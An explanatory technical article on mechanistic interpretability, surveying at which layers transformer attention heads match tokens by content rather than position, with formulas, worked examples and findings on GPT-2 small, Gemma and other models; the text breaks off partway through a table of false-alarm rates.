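# Where in a transformer's depth attention heads match tokens by content

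## What does it mean for an attention head to find a token by its content?

A transformer, the design used by nearly all current large language models, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which works on every position separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of the detailed research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

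At every position, an attention head gives each earlier position a weight that determines how much information it draws from there. In some heads the weights depend on position, as when a head always draws on the token one step back, whatever that token is. In others they depend on what the tokens are, so that at a name the head draws on the same name fifty tokens earlier. Asking at which depth these content-matching heads sit first requires a precise account of the matching. Most of the vocabulary for it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which studies transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks.

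### One attention step

Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added. What an early head adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A head in the first layer therefore has little to work with besides the tokens and their positions, while a head in the tenth can also use the results of all the layers below it. The stream has hundreds or even tens of thousands of dimensions, and a single head often works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never affect each other.

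Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the attention step in a compact notation. For the current position $i$, the head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$, which gives the query. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it multiplies $x_j$ by another learned matrix $W_K$, which gives a key. The dot product of query and key is the score of position $j$. A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

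$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head, and the product $x_j W_V$ is the value, the information that the head takes from position $j$. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so a moderately better match can get almost all of the weight. For example, if three positions have scores of 5, 1 and 1 after the division, their weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

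$W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the score and form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show the separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In their attention-only models, the second run is a linear function of the tokens. Only the QK circuit determines whether a head finds tokens by content. A head can find a token by its identity and then copy something else, such as the token's position.

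The formula has no term for position. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, a textbook-style overview from 2026, proves that shuffling the input vectors of unmasked attention shuffles the outputs in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Attention on its own therefore matches tokens by content, regardless of their order, and a model's designers have to supply position separately. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer.

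*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) defines the two behaviors by what happens to a head's attention scores when the key vectors are shuffled among the earlier positions. The head acts positionally if each position keeps its score, and symbolically if each key vector keeps its score wherever it moves. If both hold, all the scores are equal and the head spreads its attention evenly. The definition applies to one head on one input at one query position, so the same head may act positionally on one text and symbolically on another. Trained heads seldom meet either condition exactly. The looser term "content-addressing head" covers any head whose attention depends mainly on what the tokens are. Token-identity matching is the narrow case in which the head matches the same literal token.

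### Four behaviours on one sequence

Suppose a text has a start marker at position 0, token A at position 5, token B at position 6, and A again at position 20, a pattern usually written [A][B]...[A]. The table shows where four heads attend from position 20, and where they attend if the earlier A and B move to positions 9 and 10.

| Head | Attends to | What decides it | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
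| Previous-token head | 19 | a distance of one step | 19 |
| Duplicate-token head | 5, the earlier A | the same token as the current one | 9 |
| Induction head | 6, the B after it | the token before it equals the current one | 10 |
| Head at rest on the sink | 0, the start marker | no match anywhere | 0 |

The duplicate-token head and the induction head both follow the pair when it moves, so both are content-addressing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that both attends to B and raises the probability of B as the next token on repeated sequences of random tokens. The rule holds for any A and B, so the head does not depend on a memorised table of likely word pairs.

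*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies a sentence in which three of the four behaviours occur together in GPT-2 small: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went", which already carries the copied information.

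The two content-addressing heads differ in what they need from earlier layers. A duplicate-token head compares the current token with an earlier one. Both identities are in the residual stream from the start, so this head could be in the first layer. When the current token is A, an induction head attends to the token B that followed an earlier A. B need not resemble A, so the head instead matches a tag that a previous-token head has left at B's position, recording that A came just before. Olsson and colleagues describe this as attending to tokens by what happened before them, rather than by their own content. An induction head therefore needs at least one layer below it. In the small models of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads form in layer 0 and induction heads in layer 1, and models with a single layer fail the task.

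When a later head uses an earlier head's output, this is called composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) distinguishes three types by where the earlier output enters the later head. In Q-composition, it enters the query and changes what the later head attends to. In K-composition, it enters the keys and changes what the query can match. V-composition changes the information the later head moves without changing its attention weights. The induction head relies on K-composition. A group of heads that work together in this way across layers is called a circuit. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), an earlier head usually writes some structure into the residual stream and a later head reads it.

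Composition makes "content" ambiguous in deep layers. The strict definition concerns the key vector, which in those layers holds much more than the token's identity and can even hold a position. Wang and colleagues found that their duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the location of the first "John", and that heads in later layers use this location to steer attention away from it. Those later heads respond to a position, but they get it from what other heads wrote. Even for the duplicate-token heads, the claim that they match raw tokens is an inference from where they attend. Wang's team showed that these heads attend strongly to earlier copies of a token in random sequences, but for lack of time did not check whether the QK matrix compares token embeddings.

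The sink in the table's last row can make a content-addressing head look positional. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Elhage and colleagues observed that when an induction head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token and does nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The value vector at the start marker is very small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This pattern is widespread, and on a typical prompt almost 80% of all attention in Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, goes to the start marker. Averaged over ordinary text, a content-addressing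 head that uses the sink attends mostly to position 0, and its function is visible only on the rare inputs that contain a match.

### Position inside the score: RoPE

Many newer models, Llama 3 and Gemma among them, do not add position vectors at the bottom of the stack. They use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which acts inside each attention step. RoPE splits the query and the key into pairs of dimensions and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Each pair has its own speed. When the head takes the dot product, the absolute positions cancel and only the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens remains. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) writes the resulting score as a sum over pairs:

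$$s = \sum_k \left[\, a_k \cos(\theta_k \Delta) + b_k \sin(\theta_k \Delta) \,\right]$$

The coefficients $a_k$ and $b_k$ depend on content, through the query and the key, while the angles depend on distance. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. A shift of one token can therefore greatly change the fastest pair's contribution. The slowest pair turns by only about 6 degrees over a thousand tokens, so a good match in that pair scores nearly the same whether the token is near or far.

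Fast pairs are thus suited to positional heads and slow pairs to content matching. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, show how to build a previous-token head from a fast pair. Every token gets the same key, and the query is that key turned by one step, so only the key one place back lines up with it. They prove that such a head can focus on the previous token as sharply as one likes, and that attention without position encoding cannot produce it. They also find heads in Gemma 7B that closely follow the construction. Their evidence on the slow pairs is weaker. Gemma uses these pairs heavily, and the team suspects that they carry meaning. But even the slowest pair turns, and the team proves that a purely content-based match through these pairs cannot stay reliable over very long contexts.

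### Labels, depth and the three-part picture

"Content-addressing head" is a description rather than an established category in the literature. Researchers mostly use narrower labels, each with its own test. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), for example, sorts the 192 heads of one model by four scores: attention to the previous token, to the token after a matching prefix, to the start marker, and to a window of five tokens. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected dozens of labels, two of which matter for the question of depth. A retrieval head finds relevant material far back in a long text and copies it towards the output. A function-vector head's output contains a compact representation of the task shown by examples in the prompt.

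The labels for attention heads describe different properties. "Duplicate-token head" describes where a head attends, which its QK circuit determines. "Function-vector head" describes what a head outputs, but not how it chose which tokens to attend to. "Induction head" describes both where a head attends and what it outputs. Labels alone are therefore not enough to count heads by how they choose where to attend.

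To compare models of different sizes, one can convert layer numbers to relative depth: the layer's index divided by the index of the last layer, counting from zero. The first layer has relative depth 0 and the last has 1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the GPT-2 small heads from the Mary-and-John circuit, and the conversion gives:

| Heads in the circuit | Layers (of 0 to 11) | Relative depth |
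|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0.27 |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | 0.18, 0.36 |
| Induction | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 |
| Name mover (copies the answer to the output) | 9, 9, 10 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.91 |

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, a relative depth of 0.45 falls at layer 21. Relative depth works badly for very shallow networks, because an induction head in a two-layer model can only have relative depth 1, although the mechanism may be the same as in GPT-2 small.

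In a common picture of the stack, early layers hold mostly positional heads, middle layers hold the heads that match by content and build on one another through composition, and late layers hold heads that prepare the output. The 2026 overview presents much the same sequence and treats it as general knowledge. It describes attention as local or positional early on, more complex and longer-range in the middle, and more diffuse late, with some heads tied to the final prediction. Zheng and colleagues split GPT-2 small into thirds and place most of the heads that prepare an answer for output in the deep third. They warn that their scheme fits most cases but not all, and that deeper layers sometimes return to identifying material in the context.

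Other support is less direct. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured how much attention goes to the five preceding tokens in models from several families, and found more of it in early layers. They use this result to argue for four stages of processing with fuzzy boundaries. But a head can attend to a nearby token because it is near or because it matches, and this measurement cannot separate the two. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) is more relevant, because it cites earlier work which found that in many real models, heads behave positionally in early layers and symbolically in deeper ones. That supports the first part of the three-part picture but fits poorly with the third, since it describes a change from position to content with no separate output stage at the end. The GPT-2 small circuit is also a difficulty for the first part,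 because two of its duplicate-token heads are in the very first layer, below both of its previous-token heads. However, the circuit includes only the heads that one task engages, so it cannot show what the early layers mostly do. The three-part picture is best treated as a hypothesis, which would fail if content matching is common in the first layers or continues undiminished into the last ones.

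## How can one tell whether a head follows content or position?

Attention weights on ordinary text seldom show whether a head at "York" attends to "New" because "New" is the previous word or because the two words belong together. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the model text in which repetition is the only pattern a head can use, by moving tokens and checking whether the attention moves with them, or by examining the head's weights without running the model. These methods test slightly different properties, and a head's label sometimes depends on which method is used.

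### Repeated random tokens

The standard test uses a sequence of $L$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Random tokens have no grammar and form no familiar phrases, so the only useful clue in the second copy is what happened in the first. One runs the model, records the attention weight $a_{i,j}$ from each position $i$ to each earlier position $j$, and averages the weights that a head of a given type would make large:

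$$\text{Previous}(h) = \frac{1}{2L-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2L} a_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad \text{Duplicate}(h) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} a_{i,\,i-L}, \qquad \text{Induction}(h) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} a_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) writes the duplicate-token score in this form. The induction score, which Olsson and colleagues call prefix matching, measures attention to the token just after the earlier copy. In the sequence K, P, M, K, P, M, a duplicate-token head attends from the second K, at position 4, to position 1, and an induction head attends from it to position 2. If a head places weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 on the induction targets of the last three tokens, its induction score is their mean, 0.7.

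Set-ups vary between studies. Olsson's team repeats 25 random tokens four times and leaves out the most and least common tokens. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 sequences of 128 tokens, each repeated once, and labels heads with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5. Any count of heads per layer therefore depends on both the cut-off and the model. Olsson's team also found that without a start marker, some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores.

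These scores describe only the QK circuit. Olsson's team adds a copying score for the OV circuit. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much a head's output raises the logit (the unnormalised score for a candidate next token) of the token the head attends to, compared with all tokens in the sample.

The duplicate-token and induction scores should stay separate, because a head can attend to an earlier copy of a token without attending to the token after it. *HeadMem* (2026) computed both scores on sequences of 200 random tokens for the retrieval heads it detected. In Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, those heads attended to the matching token rather than the one after it.

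A high induction score does not by itself show whether a head follows content or position, or how many matching tokens it needs. In a sequence of length $L$ repeated once, the induction target is always $L-1$ steps back, so a head that simply attended $L-1$ steps back would get a perfect score. Varying $L$ rules this out. But the test almost never presents a match of a single token. At the tenth token of the second copy, for example, that token and the nine before it all match the first copy. A head that needs two or three matching tokens can therefore score as high as one that needs only one. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) shows that match length makes a large difference on other text. Across 100 windows of 2,048 tokens in the open model Mistral-7B, a token that followed a two-token match drew more than twice the attention of one that followed a one-token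 match, and a token that followed a three-token match drew even more.

Olsson's team computes the previous-token score on ordinary text, where a head that joins word pieces by content can also score high. Computing the score on random tokens removes most of that ambiguity.

Testing heads on random tokens can also overturn a label that came from a particular task. Wang and colleagues named three duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small: L0H1 (head 1 of layer 0), L0H10 and L3H0. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) recomputed the scores in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that L0H5 scored highest, and replaced L0H10 with it. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) also ranks L0H5 first, with L0H1 second and L1H11 fourth, but L3H0 is only 50th of the model's 144 heads. The three high-ranking heads also respond to repeated nouns, verbs and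 adjectives, and their average attention to such repeats is 2.8 times that of the other heads in the top 15. L3H0, the only one of Wang's three heads above the first layer, was thus labelled for its behaviour on names, while three of the four strongest heads on the general score are in the first two layers.

### Moving the tokens

A more direct test moves the tokens to different positions. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, by Felipe Urrutia and colleagues, bases a measurement on the definitions of positional and symbolic behaviour. Let $s(k,j)$ be the attention score that key $k$ would get at position $j$. This score does not depend on $k$ for a positional head, or on $j$ for a symbolic head.

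To measure how close a head comes to either, one swaps two stretches of text, $i$ and $j$. Let $v = (d_i, d_j)$ be the average attention weights on the two places before the swap, $v'$ the weights on the same places afterwards, and $\tilde v = (d_j, d_i)$ the original pair in reverse order. Then

$$\text{positional score} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha \cos(v', v), \qquad \text{symbolic score} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha \cos(v', \tilde v)$$

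where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The weights $\alpha$ sum to one and are larger for swaps between places that got very different amounts of attention. A swap between two places with equal attention says little, because $v$ and $\tilde v$ are then the same.

This invented example has four keys, A to D, at positions 1 to 4. Three heads each give them attention scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, which puts about 95% of each head's attention on A. A fourth head gives every key a score of 0. The table shows what happens when A and D swap positions.

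| Head | Attention scores at positions 1 to 4 after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows position | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Follows content | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Half of each | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Attends evenly | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before the swap, nothing distinguishes the first three heads. The last row is the even attention of a head that is both positional and symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues extend this to heads that are only nearly both, in a theorem they call the exclusion principle. Write $\lambda_j = s(j,j)$ for the original attention scores, leaving out the query's own position. The theorem bounds how much they can vary:

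$$\operatorname{Var}(\lambda) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(s(k,j) - s(j,j))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s(j,k) - s(j,j))^2\big]$$

The averages are over all pairs $j$ and $k$. The first term is zero for a purely positional head, and the second is zero for a purely symbolic one. In the example, the variance is 3. The head that follows position has terms of 0 and 6, the head that follows content has 6 and 0, and the mixed head has 1.5 and 1.5, which meets the bound exactly. No head with these four attention scores could have both terms close to zero.

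To prove the bound, we write the variance as half the average squared difference between $s(j,j)$ and $s(k,k)$ for two positions $j$ and $k$ chosen at random. This difference is the sum of $u = s(j,j) - s(k,j)$, where only the key changes, and $v = s(k,j) - s(k,k)$, where only the position changes. Since $(u+v)^2 \le 2u^2 + 2v^2$, the variance is at most the average of $u^2$ plus the average of $v^2$, which are the two terms of the bound.

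Urrutia's team applied the measure to Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 26 layers of eight heads. Each prompt contained 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about which colour one person liked. The team swapped pairs of sentences from a set of nine evenly spaced ones and compared the attention from the prompt's last token before and after. Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. Across the model, the two scores were negatively correlated.

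This is the most direct evidence for a shift from position to content with depth, but it comes from one task, and the balance changes even within that task. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question concerned the first sentence, but positional behaviour gradually overtook it as the question's target moved towards the last sentence.

The test has other limits. It uses only the attention from the last token to the listed sentences. A previous-token head at that position attends to the token just before it, which lies outside those sentences, so its scores depend on the small weights left over. Because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights, a head that places 99% of its attention on the sink and spreads the rest evenly would score close to 1 on both measures. Moving whole sentences in the prompt can also move everything that earlier layers write about them. A high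 symbolic score in a late layer could therefore reflect a match on the literal name or on something that earlier heads added.

The team also split each head by RoPE frequency, treating each rotating pair of dimensions as a small head. Gemma-2-2b has 128 such pairs per head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, as Barbero and colleagues had seen in selected heads of an earlier Gemma model. The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means their attention was nearly even. A single head can combine symbolic and positional behaviour. The first head of layer 12 scores high on both measures because most of the size of its keys lies in slow pairs and some lies in moderately fast ones.

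Experiments with small trained models suggest that this link is causal. Urrutia's team trained models with one layer, one head and one rotation speed on two tasks: returning the symbol at a given position, and returning the number attached to a given symbol. Models with slow rotation failed at the first task, and models with fast rotation failed at the second. A third task was to find the more recent of two earlier matches. The team proved that neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can solve this task in a simple one-layer model, whereas a head with two rotation speeds can use one to find the matches and the other to favor the later one. A head that looks for the latest occurrence of a word is content-addressing in the loose sense, but it will not get a pure symbolic score.

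The paper's appendix repeats the analysis on two sizes of Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2 (0.5 and 1.5 billion). In all four models, symbolic behaviour predominates when the question concerns the first sentence. The appendix shows the scores by layer as heat maps but does not quantify how they change with depth, so it does not establish how closely the four models follow Gemma.

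A follow-up study by the same group, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, suggests caution about the late layers. The group trained 12-layer models with a single head per layer on two puzzles with the same structure. In the number puzzle, each number specifies how many steps to go back; in the letter puzzle, each letter specifies which earlier letter pair to find. The number puzzle required both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones. How the two kinds of head are distributed across layers thus depends on the task, and an early layer need not be positional.

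In the number puzzle, the answer has already reached the last token by the later layers, and the heads there only preserve it. Either positional or symbolic attention could do this, but the trained heads used symbolic attention. A late head with a high symbolic score may therefore be preserving a result instead of matching tokens. The positional heads in the same puzzle also depend partly on content. The content of the current token, which supplies the query, determines how far back they attend, but the content of the keys has no effect.

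### Reading the weights

Both of the previous tests depend on the chosen input. In the first layer of GPT-2, the weights alone give a partial answer, because the input to that layer is just a token embedding plus a position vector. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, multiply out the attention score and get six terms. With $e$ for token embeddings, $p$ for position vectors and $M$ for the head's combined query and key matrix, the score of position $j$ for the query at $i$ is

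$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\overbrace{e_i M e_j^\top}^{\text{token–token}} + \overbrace{p_i M p_j^\top}^{\text{position–position}} + \overbrace{e_i M p_j^\top + p_i M e_j^\top}^{\text{mixed}}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{\overbrace{b\, e_j^\top}^{\text{token alone}} + \overbrace{b\, p_j^\top}^{\text{position alone}}}{\sigma_j}$$

The divisors $\sigma$ come from layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before attention. The vector $b$ comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. The last two terms do not depend on the current token or its position, so they favour the same earlier tokens or positions for every query.

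Two heads of this layer look quite different under the split. In head 1, which is L0H1 from the Mary-and-John circuit, the token–token term is largest when the two tokens are identical. This confirms that the head's weights compare token embeddings, which Wang and colleagues had not checked. In head 7, the term is high for tokens that together form a word or a name, with no preference for identical tokens. For the query "iens", the highest-ranking of all 50,257 tokens is "sap", which completes "sapiens", and the next is "Al", which completes "Aliens".

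| Property | Head 1 | Head 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the token–token term over sampled tokens | −47 to 127 | −35 to 31 |
| How well that term picks out common two-token sequences (0.5 is chance) | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Attention on real text | mostly to its own position | mostly to the nearest tokens |

The third row follows from the terms. The current token is always identical to itself, so a head that matches identical tokens attends to its own position unless an earlier copy draws some of that attention. The self-attention score in *What Survives the Reset* is therefore a useful complement to the duplicate-token score. In head 7, the position terms favour nearby tokens, and the token–token term selects those in the same word, so the head's attention to the previous token on ordinary text reflects both position and content.

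Kamoda and colleagues also removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention changed. The mixed terms contributed little. The token-alone term contributed a lot, and in head 7 it had a strong negative correlation with token frequency (−0.68). This head therefore attends more to rare tokens whatever the query is, which is an effect of content but doesn't involve a match between query and key.

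*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes the same layer more simply. Each attention weight is approximately a positional factor times a content factor, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. The positional factor is the attention each position would receive if every position held the same token. For the six heads that Gibson studied in detail, the approximation typically misplaces about 5% of the attention. These heads spread their attention broadly, and it declines slowly with distance and depends only weakly on content. In effect they average over the surrounding text, and later parts of the layer use the result to detect, for example, British rather than American spelling. One of the six is L0H10, the head that lost its duplicate-token label when Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed the scores. A head that doesn't attend to a fixed position may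 therefore still do very little content matching.

These decompositions do not extend easily to other layers and models. Above the first layer, the residual stream no longer divides neatly into a token part and a position part. In RoPE models, position never enters the stream as a separate vector, and Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no constant term in the query. A weight measure that works under one position scheme can give reversed results under another. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) ranked heads by a score computed from their QK weights. In models with RoPE, the five strongest previous-token heads typically ranked in the top fifth. They ranked in the bottom quarter in models with learned position vectors, as in GPT-2, or with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

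### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" refers to both a mechanism and a behaviour, and evidence for the behaviour does not establish the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues used it for the pairing of a previous-token head with a later head in two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues instead defined it by behaviour, as prefix matching plus copying, because the weights are much harder to analyse in large models with feed-forward networks.

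In small attention-only models, the two definitions largely agree. For each head, Olsson's team traced the path from token embeddings through earlier previous-token heads into the head's keys, and used the weights along it to measure whether the combined matrix favours a match between equal tokens. This measure correlated well with the behavioural score. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the directions in which one head writes to the residual stream with those from which a later head reads its keys. In a two-layer model, the overlap was large only between the two main previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. A large overlap shows that one head can pass information to another, but not that it does so on a given text.

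The simple mechanism is incomplete even in two-layer models. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a replication in which his group replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the loss from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention only to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches recovered a further 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

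*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a former Redwood researcher, argues that the gap is wider in large models. A head can complete repeated sequences in other ways, such as matching a longer prefix or finding the earlier token's position and attending to the position after it. A head may also do something more complex on natural text and use induction only when the tokens are random and there is nothing else to use. Olsson's team found heads of this sort that attend to the corresponding word in a translation of the same sentence.

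In the post's example from GPT-2 small, two heads that Wang and colleagues call induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, are in the top 10% of the model on both prefix matching and copying. So are the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. If we classify heads by these scores alone, all four are induction heads, and the type extends from the middle of the network to a relative depth of 0.82, rather than stopping at 0.55 as it does when we classify heads by their role in the circuit.

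The scores can also miss heads. In a comment under the post, its writer describes replacing the distant context in a head's input with unrelated text and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on that context despite having low induction scores. Methods that trace an attention score to particular features of the query and the key might show what, if anything, those heads match.

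## Are the early layers positional, or do they match tokens too?

According to the three-part picture, heads in the lowest layers attend mainly by position. Studies of models with RoPE partly support this, since some first-layer heads attend at a fixed distance whatever the tokens are. GPT-2 small is the main counterexample. Its first two layers contain heads that attend almost entirely to tokens identical to the current one, and its clearest previous-token heads are in later layers.

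### Positional heads in the first layer

Barbero and colleagues (2024) measured how much each layer of Gemma 7B uses each RoPE pair. A pair's contribution to the attention score cannot exceed the length of the query in that pair times the length of the key, so if both are short, the pair can hardly affect where the head attends. They averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads of each layer. Slow pairs had the longest vectors at every layer, while fast pairs were noticeably active mainly in the first and last layers.

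Two heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast pairs. Head 8 attends to the previous token, and head 5 attends to the current token, as does another head in the last layer. A head that attends only to its own position moves no information between tokens. The team could not explain why the model learns such heads and suggested that they might be a flaw of training.

The previous-token pattern follows from the construction described earlier, with one key for all tokens and a query turned by one step. Take a single pair that turns by $g$ radians per token, and let $r$ be the length of the key in that pair. A distance of $\Delta$ tokens puts an angle of $g\Delta$ between query and key. The query's extra step takes $g$ off this angle, and the score becomes

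$$s(\Delta) = r^2 \cos\big(g(\Delta - 1)\big)$$

At a distance of one token, the angle is zero and the score is at its maximum. The score doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, because $r$ is the same for all of them. The table gives the score as a fraction of that maximum, calculated with Gemma's rotation speeds.

| Distance in tokens | Fastest pair alone | Average of the ten fastest pairs | Slowest pair |
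|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.20 | 1.00 |

The slowest pair cannot single out the previous token. The fastest pair can, but it gives the token seven back nearly the same score, because the six additional tokens turn it by six radians, which is almost a full turn. Pairs with slightly different speeds do not line up at that distance, so a head that combines several of them has one clear peak.

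Head 8 follows this construction only roughly. On seven tokens that Barbero's team examined, the previous token's score was between 18% and 45% of the limit set by the vector lengths. That is still enough, because the previous token's score was always at least 10 higher than the current token's, which gives it more than 20,000 times the current token's weight after the softmax.

Gemma's first layer therefore has positional heads, but they are a small minority of its 16 heads. Slow pairs have the longest vectors there too. Fast pairs also become prominent again in the last layers, although the three-part picture includes no positional heads there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team found the same general preference for slow pairs and, in the last layer, another head that attends to the current token.

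Other studies also find local attention in early layers. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* reports that the strongest previous-token head in Llama-3-8B is in layer 0. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model joins the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split, and attributes the signal to three heads in layer 1. In 6,254 pairs of words that share their first piece but not their second, the heads' outputs at the second piece had cosine similarities of 0.834 to 0.998 within a pair. The heads therefore seem to carry information about the first piece to the next position, largely regardless of which piece is there. But cosine similarity ignores the size of the outputs, so the second piece may still affect how strongly the heads do this.

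Counting previous-token heads can understate how common attention to the previous token is. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model into many simple components. Head 1 of layer 1 is the model's clearest previous-token head and puts most of its attention on the previous token, but many other heads, including some in the same layer, also give that token substantial attention. The paper traces much of this attention to one query component and one key component that act together across several heads. A threshold applied to each head separately would miss most of these heads.

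### Heads that detect a repeated token

*The Anxiety of Influence*, by Peter Balogh, provides the most detailed evidence of token matching in early layers. Balogh wrote 100 sets of three sentences. The first sentence in each set repeats a content word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". The second has the same structure but no repeated content word. The third replaces the second "doctor" with a synonym such as "physician".

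Selectivity is the average attention from a repeated token to its first occurrence, divided by the average attention from an unrepeated token to a random earlier position. A head qualified if its selectivity was above 3, its average attention to the first occurrence was above 0.05, and that attention fell below 0.01 for fewer than 10% of repeats. Four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small qualified.

| Head | Attention to the first occurrence | Baseline attention | Selectivity | Attention to a synonym, relative to a repeat |
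|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 146 | 0.08 |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 74 | 0.01 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 53 | 0.29 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 0.005 | 51 | 0.25 |

The cut-off hardly matters, because the next head had a selectivity of only 2.7. The same four heads also stood out on 761 Wikipedia passages, with selectivities of 15 to 54. A model with the same architecture and random weights had no such heads, so training produced them.

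The first three heads give the earlier copy a little under half of their attention. This is close to the expected maximum, because the current token also matches itself. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT 2*, a post that analyses the weights of these heads, describes L0H5 as dividing its attention almost evenly among all identical tokens, so with one earlier copy, each of the two gets about half. L0H1 favours nearby copies, so even a head that selects tokens by identity can take distance into account.

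### A disputed control

A head might attend to a repeated word only because it attends to everything that came before. Balogh's first test of this increased the number of distinct tokens and the length of the text together, so their effects could not be separated. The improved version fixed the length at 200 tokens, varied the number of distinct tokens in the earlier text, and then presented tokens that had not occurred before. A new token counts as a false alarm if the head gives more than 0.1 of its attention from that token to the earlier text.

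| Distinct earlier tokens | L0H5 | L0H1 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Comparison heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 0.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

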